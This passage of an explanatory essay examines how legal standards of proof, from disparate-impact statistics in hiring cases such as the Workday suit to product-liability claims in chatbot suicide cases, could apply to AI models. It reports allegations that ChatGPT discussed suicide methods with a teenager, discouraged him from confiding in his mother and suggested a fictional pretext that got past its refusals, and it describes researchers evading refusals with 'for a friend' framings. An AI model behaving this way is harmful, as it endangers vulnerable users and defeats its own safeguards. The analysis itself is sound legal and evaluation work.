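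Courts more often ask whether chance could explain the disparity. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), Mexican Americans made up 79% of a Texas county's population but only 339 (39%) of the 870 people summoned for grand juries over 11 years. A random draw would be expected to include about 688 Mexican Americans, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court remarked that, in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It repeated the test later that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*.

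To compare the hiring rates of two groups, p₁ and p₂, an analyst calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants and p is the hiring rate for both groups together. What courts call the number of standard deviations is z. A value of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The two measures can give opposite answers, as in these hypothetical examples.

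| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Women hired | 520 of 2,000 (26%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Ratio of women's rate to men's | 0.87, passes four-fifths | 0.60, fails four-fifths |
| Standard deviations | 2.8, hard to attribute to chance | 1.3, compatible with chance |

The small employer's failure is very weak evidence. If it filled its 16 jobs by choosing at random from the 40 applicants, it would fail the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time, because any split other than eight men and eight women gives a ratio below 0.8. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

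With software, the opposite problem is more likely. If a tool scored a million men and a million women and recommended 30% of the men and 29.87% of the women, the difference would be two standard deviations. The court would then have to decide whether such a small difference matters.

Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show practical significance. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 455 of 508 white police officers passed a written promotion test, compared with 50 of 64 Black officers. The gap was 2.68 standard deviations, but the Black officers' pass rate was 87% of the white officers' rate, and the gap would have fallen below two standard deviations if two more Black officers had passed. A federal appeals court held that the test did not have a disparate impact. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), another appeals court declined to require practical significance. That case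 concerned a drug test that more than 99% of white officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed.

The Boston case also shows how the four-fifths rule can hide a large difference in a rare outcome. If 99.5% of one group and 98.5% of another pass, the second group fails three times as often, but the ratio of the pass rates is 0.99, which makes the difference seem trivial. Violations by AI models are often rare too, so comparing the rates of replies without violations would make nearly every model look fair.

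A disparity above two standard deviations doesn't guarantee success either. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court Recommends Denial Of Class Certification* (2026), a law firm's account of a pay discrimination suit against Bloomberg, describes an analysis that controlled for experience, performance ratings and other factors and found that women earned 3.1% less than men nationally (1.64 standard deviations) and 4.4% less in New York (2.29). The magistrate judge recommended against a class action because there was too little evidence that the women shared a common claim.

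### Choosing the comparison group

The statistical evidence in the *Hazelwood* case depended on the comparison group. The Hazelwood school district, near St. Louis, hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the city of St. Louis was included, and 5.7% if it was not. With the city included, the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without it, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

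The city was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black, which may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Supreme Court therefore sent the case back for the trial court to decide which labor market was the right comparison. Better statistics on the 405 hires would not have settled that. Courts can often avoid the question if they have records of everyone who applied, because they can compare the applicants with those the employer selected, although an employer's reputation may also affect who applies.

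### A regular practice or isolated acts

*Castaneda*, *Hazelwood* and *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) all concerned intentional discrimination, for which statistics serve as evidence of motive. *Teamsters* provides the best-known legal test for whether discrimination is systematic. The government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its best driving jobs. The Supreme Court required the government to prove more than isolated or accidental acts by showing that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure", meaning "the regular rather than the unusual practice".

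Only 8 of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, although these groups made up 5% and 4% of its workforce. Witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents. Together, this evidence made it hard to blame the numbers on a shortage of qualified applicants or the incidents on a few bad managers, as the company could have tried to do if the government had presented only one kind of evidence. Once the government had proved the pattern, the court could presume that the company had discriminated against each affected applicant, and the company had to show a lawful reason for each rejection.

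In *Teamsters*, the Court asked whether discrimination was the company's normal practice, without specifying what percentage of decisions must be discriminatory. This test is closer to asking whether a behavior occurs reliably under stated conditions than whether its overall rate is high. A model that marks down every applicant with a gap in employment would be following a regular practice even if few applicants have such gaps. However, the *Teamsters* claim required proof that the company intended to discriminate, so the test can't be applied unchanged to a rule that concerns only outputs.

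### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected each time, in some cases within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The suit is unusual because it targets the software vendor rather than the companies that rejected him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

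Mobley's 100 rejections were a good reason to examine Workday's software, but they are weak evidence of its effect on older applicants as a group. Citing testimony from a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about one in 2,700. But if the jobs were competitive and his chance was 2% each time, the probability would be 13%. Among millions of applicants, many will have such a record by chance, and they are the people most likely to sue.

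In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is only "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and that the sole consequence of preliminary certification is that potential members are notified. Workday could later argue, with more evidence, that the members' claims were too different to hear together.

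Lin reasoned that the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40 has one answer for the whole group. The collective covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. It excludes people whom the software screened using only criteria the employer had chosen. Lin wrote that Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet in that case.

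The plaintiffs have since won several preliminary rulings, none of which found that the software discriminates. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that in March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she refused in July to allow an immediate appeal. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that in June she also let claims under California law proceed for people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because they alleged that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California.

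In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's November 10 response, which opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective. More than 15,000 people had joined the collective, but Workday argued that for most of them there was no evidence its AI had scored them. It also said the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and worked only if an employer switched them on. A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027.

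### What the records would have to show

According to Workday, the records the plaintiffs obtained contained no age data, so their expert did not analyze age. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the case has gone on for almost four years without anyone measuring whether the software recommends older applicants less often than younger ones, which is the central question in the age claim.

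To measure it, an analyst would need to know, for each application, the job, whether each feature was on, the score, the applicant's age and what happened next. Much of this data exists. Workday confirmed in 2025 that it can see which features its customers have enabled and can identify an applicant's score on Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. Sample size would not be a problem. With 20,000 applications in each age group and recommendation rates around 30%, a difference of one percentage point would exceed two standard deviations, if the applications were independent.

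Lin suggested using a substitute for age, such as graduation year. This would misclassify some people, such as those who finished college at 45, and random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If 10% of the people labeled "over 40" are younger and 10% of those labeled "under 40" are older, a true gap of 5 points will appear as about 4. More seriously, older applicants may leave out their graduation year to hide their age, so the applications that include it may not represent the rest.

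The parties also have to decide what counts as a recommendation. Candidate Skills Match rates applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin did not decide which ratings qualify. Suppose it rates 10% of younger applicants and 7% of older ones as strong, but 50% of younger applicants and 46% of older ones as at least good. The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's is 0.70 if only "strong" counts as a recommendation and 0.92 if "good" also counts. The fairest choice is the cutoff employers use to decide whom to interview. If they use different cutoffs, the analyst should report the result for each.

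Pooling applicants from many employers can also create a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose one employer's software recommends 50% of all applicants and another's recommends 10%, regardless of age. If 800 of 1,000 younger applicants apply to the first employer and 200 to the second, while 200 of 1,000 older applicants apply to the first and 800 to the second, the overall recommendation rates will be 42% for younger applicants and 18% for older ones. To avoid this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, an analyst can compare applicants for the same job and then combine the differences. Lin was right that a common practice can have a net effect even if its effect varies between employers, but the analyst can't measure that effect just by pooling everyone.

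Workday pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing employers with and without the feature is a good way to look for its effect, but this comparison proves little because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and the reports come from people who joined the suit because employers had turned them down.

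A better comparison would use all applicants. Suppose employers with the feature switched on interview 10% of younger applicants and 7% of older ones, and employers without it interview 10% and 9%. The age gap is 3 points with the feature and 1 point without it, so the feature may account for the 2-point difference. The two groups of employers may differ in other ways, so the best evidence would come from employers that switched the feature on partway through the period. If the age gap widened at most of them soon afterward, and not at similar employers that never used the feature, it would be hard to attribute the change to anything else.

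If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, they may find the third step easier than in a dispute over interviews or written tests. Their experts could change the software, for instance by removing graduation dates from its inputs, then score the same applications again and see whether the gap shrinks. To show that the new version is equally effective, they would also need data on how well the people it recommends do the job, which employers have only for people they hired.

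### Changing only the name

Researchers can also test a hiring model without applicant data by giving it the same résumé under different names. Because only the name changes, a difference in the average score must come from the name.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a preference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so they can't be compared with the four-fifths rule.

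In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked chat models to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Among otherwise similar candidates, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. An and colleagues estimated that this would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. A three-point drop would pass the four-fifths rule if the hiring rate fell from 30% to 27%, but not if it fell from 10% to 7%.

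Both studies found that Black men are at a disadvantage, but their results for women were opposite. They tested different kinds of model, so each may be right about its own. All of those models are now old, and an employer can't infer from either study how its own software treats women.

Name tests can establish what causes a difference better than applicant data can, but they may miss much of the disparity. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and would still list it if a tester changed his name. Addresses, former employers and years of experience can also signal protected traits to software. One Workday plaintiff alleges that gaps in employment can reveal a history of illness. A tool that receives no names would pass a name test but could still have a large disparate impact.

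Conversely, a model may react to names in a test but have little effect on actual hiring, because the employer hides names or ignores the score. Applicant records include every clue and show what happened to real people, but the groups in them also differ in qualifications and in the jobs they choose, which can also affect outcomes. The two kinds of evidence are therefore most useful together. If older applicants receive lower scores in the records, and changing only the graduation year lowers scores in a test, the software's use of age is probably at least part of the cause.

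### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, including by dismissing lawsuits. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* reports that the agency's enforcement plan now prioritizes disparate treatment (intentional discrimination).

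On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional because it pressured employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that tests and similar procedures were related to the job. Plaintiffs would also have to show that their alternative was just as effective, taking cost into account.

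Under that standard, race and sex claims against Workday would probably fail even with strong proof of a disparity, because comparing an applicant's skills with a job posting is clearly rational. But the opinion is the executive branch's view, which courts don't have to adopt. Former federal officials replied that it relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The statute also requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that it is. The worry about quotas is more substantial, and the Supreme Court has warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone could raise serious constitutional questions.

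The four-fifths rule may soon disappear from the EEOC's regulations. The National Law Review reports that the agency planned to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its rules, according to NT Lakis.

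The EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job, as Greene (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. These reports can help investigators decide where to look, but they would not settle a case like Mobley's because they cover employees, not applicants.

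Private plaintiffs can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines because it rests on a statute. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, so it doesn't directly threaten Mobley's age claims, which have advanced furthest in his case.

State and local rules also remain. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October 1 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit comparing selection or scoring rates by sex and by race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an analysis of age. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day.

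### From applicants to prompts

Several parts of this doctrine would work well for AI models in general. An accuser would not have to prove what the developer intended, which is often impossible when a behavior emerges from training. The accuser would have to name a specific practice, which means identifying the model version, filter or system prompt responsible. Once an outsider has established a disparity, it makes sense to have the developer explain it, because the developer can rerun the model and search its logs.

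The search for a better alternative may be the part of disparate-impact law that carries over best to AI models. If a second filter blocks the same amount of dangerous material but refuses half as many harmless questions written in African American English, the developer will struggle to defend the first filter. This test doesn't require agreement on an acceptable error rate, because it compares two versions that the developer could use.

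Hiring cases begin with a pool of real people who chose to apply. The plaintiffs suing Workday can't invent older applicants to make its software look worse. But someone testing a chatbot usually has to invent the prompts, and can create or remove a disparity by choosing different topics, as in tests for political slant.

A random sample of real conversations is the nearest equivalent to an applicant pool. But chat logs seldom record users' race or sex. Different groups may also ask about different things, so a difference in answers may reflect a difference in questions. An analyst would have to compare similar requests, much as a court compares applicants for the same job. Outcomes are also harder to measure than in hiring, where an applicant either gets an interview or doesn't, because someone has to judge whether one piece of advice is worse than another.

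Many prohibited behaviors have no comparison group. Producing sexual images of children or blackmailing an executive is wrong even if a model does it equally often to every group. Disparate-impact law, by contrast, allows a practice that treats every group equally badly, such as a hiring test that rejects 99% of men and 99% of women. A rule against behavior that is wrong in itself therefore has to state how much of it is too much.

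## Chatbots, suicide and product liability: proof from an individual injury

Under product liability law, a court can find a product's design defective after a single injury, without first setting a limit on how often the product may do harm. The injured person or their family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Since 2024, families have used this law to sue chatbot makers over suicides. Their main evidence is the record of one person's conversations, often thousands of messages long.

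### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The company runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had spent months talking to characters from *Game of Thrones* before he died at 14. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for real people, let them hold sexual conversations with a child, and done little to protect minors or users in crisis. Garcia's evidence included screenshots of his chats. In one from shortly before his death, a character asked him to "come home" to her.

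Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters write. It also told CBS News that the user had rewritten some of the characters' replies to make them more explicit, which the app allowed. A screenshot can't show whether the user rewrote a reply, so a court would need the app's own record of who wrote each line.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia* to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the case settled before she reached the merits. The court therefore never decided whether the app was defective. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company has since gone bankrupt.

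Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died that April after using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for seven months. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, blames several design features: a memory that stored personal details, a humanlike manner, a habit of affirming whatever the user felt, and constant invitations to keep talking. According to the transcripts it quotes, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, told him it was wise for now not to confide in his mother, and offered to help him write a farewell letter. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave one.

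The Raines also rely on OpenAI's instructions for the model. They say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users who raised the subject a space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

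Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, which the Raines attribute to the February change. His usage alone can't prove that, because his condition was also getting worse. OpenAI's logs could provide a better test. If conversations about self-harm became longer for many users just after February 12, and conversations on other subjects did not, the new instruction would be the most likely cause.

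OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also denied that ChatGPT caused his death, citing messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI further argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

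In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' case with 11 others for pretrial purposes. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, expects three suits it filed in October to join these cases. One concerns a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, and two concern adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

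### One person's complete record

OpenAI accuses the Raines of quoting "selective portions" of the chats, much as it accused The New York Times of cherry-picking. Selective quotation is simple to remedy here because the full record exists and is finite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI gave the court the complete transcripts under seal. When one side offers part of a conversation, American evidence rules generally let the other side introduce the rest.

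Both sides also offer totals. The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, while OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help. These totals may overlap, because a reply urging Adam to call a suicide hotline could count toward both. The Raines' own account includes occasions when ChatGPT suggested that Adam seek help and then continued the conversation. The dispute is about whether that was enough, and totals can't resolve it, because one dangerous reply on the last night could matter more than 100 good ones earlier. Clinicians could help by rating every reply to a message about self-harm, in order, without knowing which side had hired them.

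The most useful numbers come from OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm. According to Edelson PC, it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Weekly flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. The flags show what OpenAI's system had detected and when, but they don't measure how often the model broke a rule, since a flagged message may be a cry for help that the model answered well.

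The Raines say that OpenAI credits this software with up to 99.8% accuracy. If it is wrong about 0.2% of messages, whether or not they concern self-harm, then 20,000 messages between Adam and ChatGPT, none of them about self-harm, would produce about 40 false flags, far fewer than 377. Mistakes at that rate can't explain the record, although a novelist writing about suicide might also have collected hundreds of flags.

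### Two tests for a defective design

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous even when it is made as intended. California has two tests for a design defect, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win under either.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury weighs how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would be. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Disparate-impact law similarly shifts the burden to the party that knows more about its own choices.

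Many other states require plaintiffs to prove more. They follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law, which requires a plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test.

The family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, whose case the court has joined with *Raine*, invokes both of California's tests (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Which test applies will affect how much technical evidence the families need. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors probably don't need an expert to tell them that a homework helper shouldn't discuss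 suicide methods with a child. But whether a chatbot should end a conversation with a desperate person is a clinical question, and most people have no settled expectation about it, so the risk-benefit test suits it better.

As alternatives, the Raines propose checking every user's age, giving parents control over minors' accounts, and automatically ending conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also point out that OpenAI already blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That is good evidence that blocking is technically feasible. It is much weaker evidence about the harm blocking could do, because refusing to print song lyrics harms nobody, whereas refusing to talk may leave a suicidal person feeling more alone.

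OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam's death. In federal court, Rule 407 would keep the family from using that change to prove a defect, though they could use it to show that such controls were feasible if OpenAI disputed this. The rule exists so that companies aren't punished for improving their products. But California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. This matters for AI models because developers release new versions every few months, and each one may show a safer design.

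### Why one injury can be enough

Every copy of a product has the same design. If a ladder breaks because its rungs are too thin, the other ladders of that model have thin rungs too, and nobody needs to know how many have broken. The court also only has to decide whether to compensate one person, so it needs to know what happened to that person.

This reasoning fits language models imperfectly. Every user of GPT-4o had the same trained network, but two people who typed the same words could receive different replies. One terrible reply may be typical of the design or extremely rare, and no one can tell which from the transcript alone. Some of the Raines' allegations avoid this problem because they concern features that did not vary at random. The memory feature and the instruction not to quit the conversation applied every day that Adam used ChatGPT with those settings.

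An expert could replay the record by giving the same version of GPT-4o the conversation up to and including each critical message, generating 100 new replies to that message, and counting how many were dangerous. If 70 were dangerous, the design usually produced a dangerous reply at that point, as it did for Adam. The expert could then repeat the test with one of the proposed safeguards switched on. A replay can't show how the whole conversation would have gone, because Adam might have written something else after a different reply. It also requires the original model, which OpenAI has withdrawn from ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs need a court to make sure OpenAI preserves a working copy.

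### Where the rate comes back

Although no rule requires the Raines to prove a violation rate, rates matter to the risk-benefit test because it weighs the likelihood of the danger and the drawbacks of the alternative. Suppose a chatbot's maker could add a safeguard that ends any conversation flagged for self-harm. Each year it would prevent six deaths but wrongly cut off 300,000 people, some of whom the chatbot was helping. If one in 50,000 of those cut off died as a result, the safeguard would cause as many deaths as it prevented. If one in a million did, it would clearly be worth having. The jury would need some evidence about both groups, and a single transcript comes from only one of them.

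Moderation software poses the same problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, software that is wrong 0.2% of the time would produce about 500 correct flags and 2,000 false ones per million messages. Ending a conversation at the first flag would be wrong four times out of five. But a rule that acted only after 20 flags in a week would wrongly affect very few users, mostly people writing about suicide for other reasons, and it would have applied to Adam before he died. The plaintiffs' case is much stronger if they propose a rule like that as their alternative.

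Foreseeability also depends on how many people use the product. A company can hardly be expected to design for a use that no one would have predicted. But with hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare kind of conversation happens every day, and a developer with access to the logs will struggle to claim that it was unforeseeable.

### Other people's transcripts

The Raines will presumably want to show the jury that ChatGPT treated other people the same way. American courts admit evidence of other accidents to prove a defect only if they happened under substantially similar circumstances. California's Supreme Court applied this rule to crashes of the same type of aircraft in *Elsworth v. Beech Aircraft* (1984). The rule keeps a jury from inferring a defect from unrelated accidents and avoids a separate trial about each one. Courts are more lenient when the evidence serves only to show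 that the manufacturer knew of a danger, and require only that the earlier incident was similar enough to alert the manufacturer.

The lawyers who asked for the joint proceeding argued in San Francisco Superior Court filings that their cases concerned the same product "and even version". Judge Stephen Murphy joined the cases to manage them efficiently, so his order doesn't settle whether they are similar enough to serve as evidence for one another. The name "GPT-4o" also doesn't identify a single version, because OpenAI updated the model several times under that name. One update, in late April 2025, made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Adam died two weeks before that update, so transcripts from it would be poor evidence of the design he used.

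The system around the model also matters. A conversation with the memory feature off, or through the API, would not show how memory affected Adam. The length of the conversation can matter as much as the model version, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A transcript of a single question and answer, even on the same subject, is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaved over months of conversation with him.

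The best comparison would be another teenager who used the same version, with memory on, over a similar period, and who disclosed suicidal thoughts. The case brought by First County Bank is less similar. The bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. The son's conversations with ChatGPT may help to show that GPT-4o affirmed whatever users told it, if the plaintiffs define the defect that way, but they would not help to show that it gave dangerous answers about suicide. A broader definition of the defect will make more incidents count as similar, but it will also make it harder to prove that the defect caused a particular death.

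Even ten very similar transcripts would prove only that Adam's experience was not unique. Like the examples in Exhibit J, they come from a search for bad cases, so they can't show how common such cases are.

### When the user provoked it

Product liability law has long required manufacturers to design for misuse that they could reasonably foresee. Makers of chairs and cars, for example, have to account for people standing on chairs and driving too fast. This rule matters for chatbots because developers often respond to a disturbing transcript by saying that the user provoked it. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was the sole cause of the injury and was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages according to the user's share of the fault.

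By this standard, OpenAI's argument from its terms of use looks weak, because a ban on discussing self-harm shows that the company expected some users to discuss it. In one quoted exchange, ChatGPT at first resisted a question from Adam, then answered when he said he was creating a character. The Raines say ChatGPT had given him this idea by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of fiction. This exchange is even more damaging to OpenAI's argument, because it is hard to call a way around the safeguards unforeseeable when the product suggests it.

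Foreseeability is also a better criterion for adverse findings than whether the prompt was "adversarial", the word X Corp. and xAI used for some of the requests sent to Grok. A developer can foresee a pretext that a teenager can think of in a few seconds. Ordinary users will not type a sequence of symbols that a computer found after a million attempts, but a developer should foresee that a criminal might if the output is valuable enough. The evaluator can support a claim that a prompt was foreseeable by checking how often prompts of that type appear in real conversations or on public forums.

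### Screening the experts

In federal court, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that a 2023 amendment added the standard of proof, more likely than not, to the rule because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

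The Supreme Court told judges how to assess the reliability of expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by two families who blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects. A judge can ask whether the expert's theory or method can be and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. Judges weigh these factors, so an expert who fails one can still testify.

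Expert testimony that GPT-4o encouraged suicidal thinking in vulnerable users would be weak if it rested on 50 upsetting transcripts, because nobody could say how the expert had chosen them or what would have counted against the theory. An experiment with prompts fixed in advance, repeated runs and a comparison model would be much stronger evidence. If another AI model scored the replies, the expert would have to compare its scores with clinicians' judgments to obtain an error rate. Disagreement among the clinicians limits how precise that rate can be. In OpenAI's October 2025 study, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

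*Raine* is in a California court, where *Daubert* doesn't apply. But California judges must also exclude speculative expert opinions, under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), and new scientific techniques must have gained general acceptance in their field. That could be hard to show for evaluation methods that are only a year or two old.

Causation may be the hardest subject for the experts. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so at that rate about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of the dead will have left troubling conversations behind, so counting such cases can't establish that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

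In suits over drugs and chemicals, experts often start from the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If the exposure raises everyone's risk by the same factor, the probability that it caused a given exposed person's illness is

1 − 1/RR.

This probability is 33% at a relative risk of 1.5 and 67% at a relative risk of 3. It passes one half, the civil standard, when the relative risk exceeds 2. When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required the families' experts to show a relative risk above 2. A comparable figure for chatbots would be hard to obtain and easy to misread, since people already in distress may be more likely to confide in one. Unlike most plaintiffs in drug cases, however, the families in chatbot cases have transcripts. These can show what the chatbot told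 a person and how that person responded, sometimes within minutes, which may persuade a jury without an estimate of relative risk.

Federal rulemakers have also considered what to do when AI produces the evidence and no expert vouches for it. The proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to such output. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require reasonable notice to the other side. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body above the committee agreed in June to send the rule back for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) describes plans for a small fall conference on it. Bloomberg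 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Rule 707 would matter less to these lawsuits than its subject suggests, because the families offer ChatGPT's replies as the conduct they complain about, not as expert opinions for the jury to believe. The rule would become relevant if a party in federal court ran 10,000 replies through an automated grader and offered the resulting percentage through a witness who couldn't explain how the grader worked.

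### Two measurements from outside the courtroom

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of ChatGPT called *Fake Friend*. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds interested in self-harm, extreme dieting and drugs. They then sent each of 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a school presentation.

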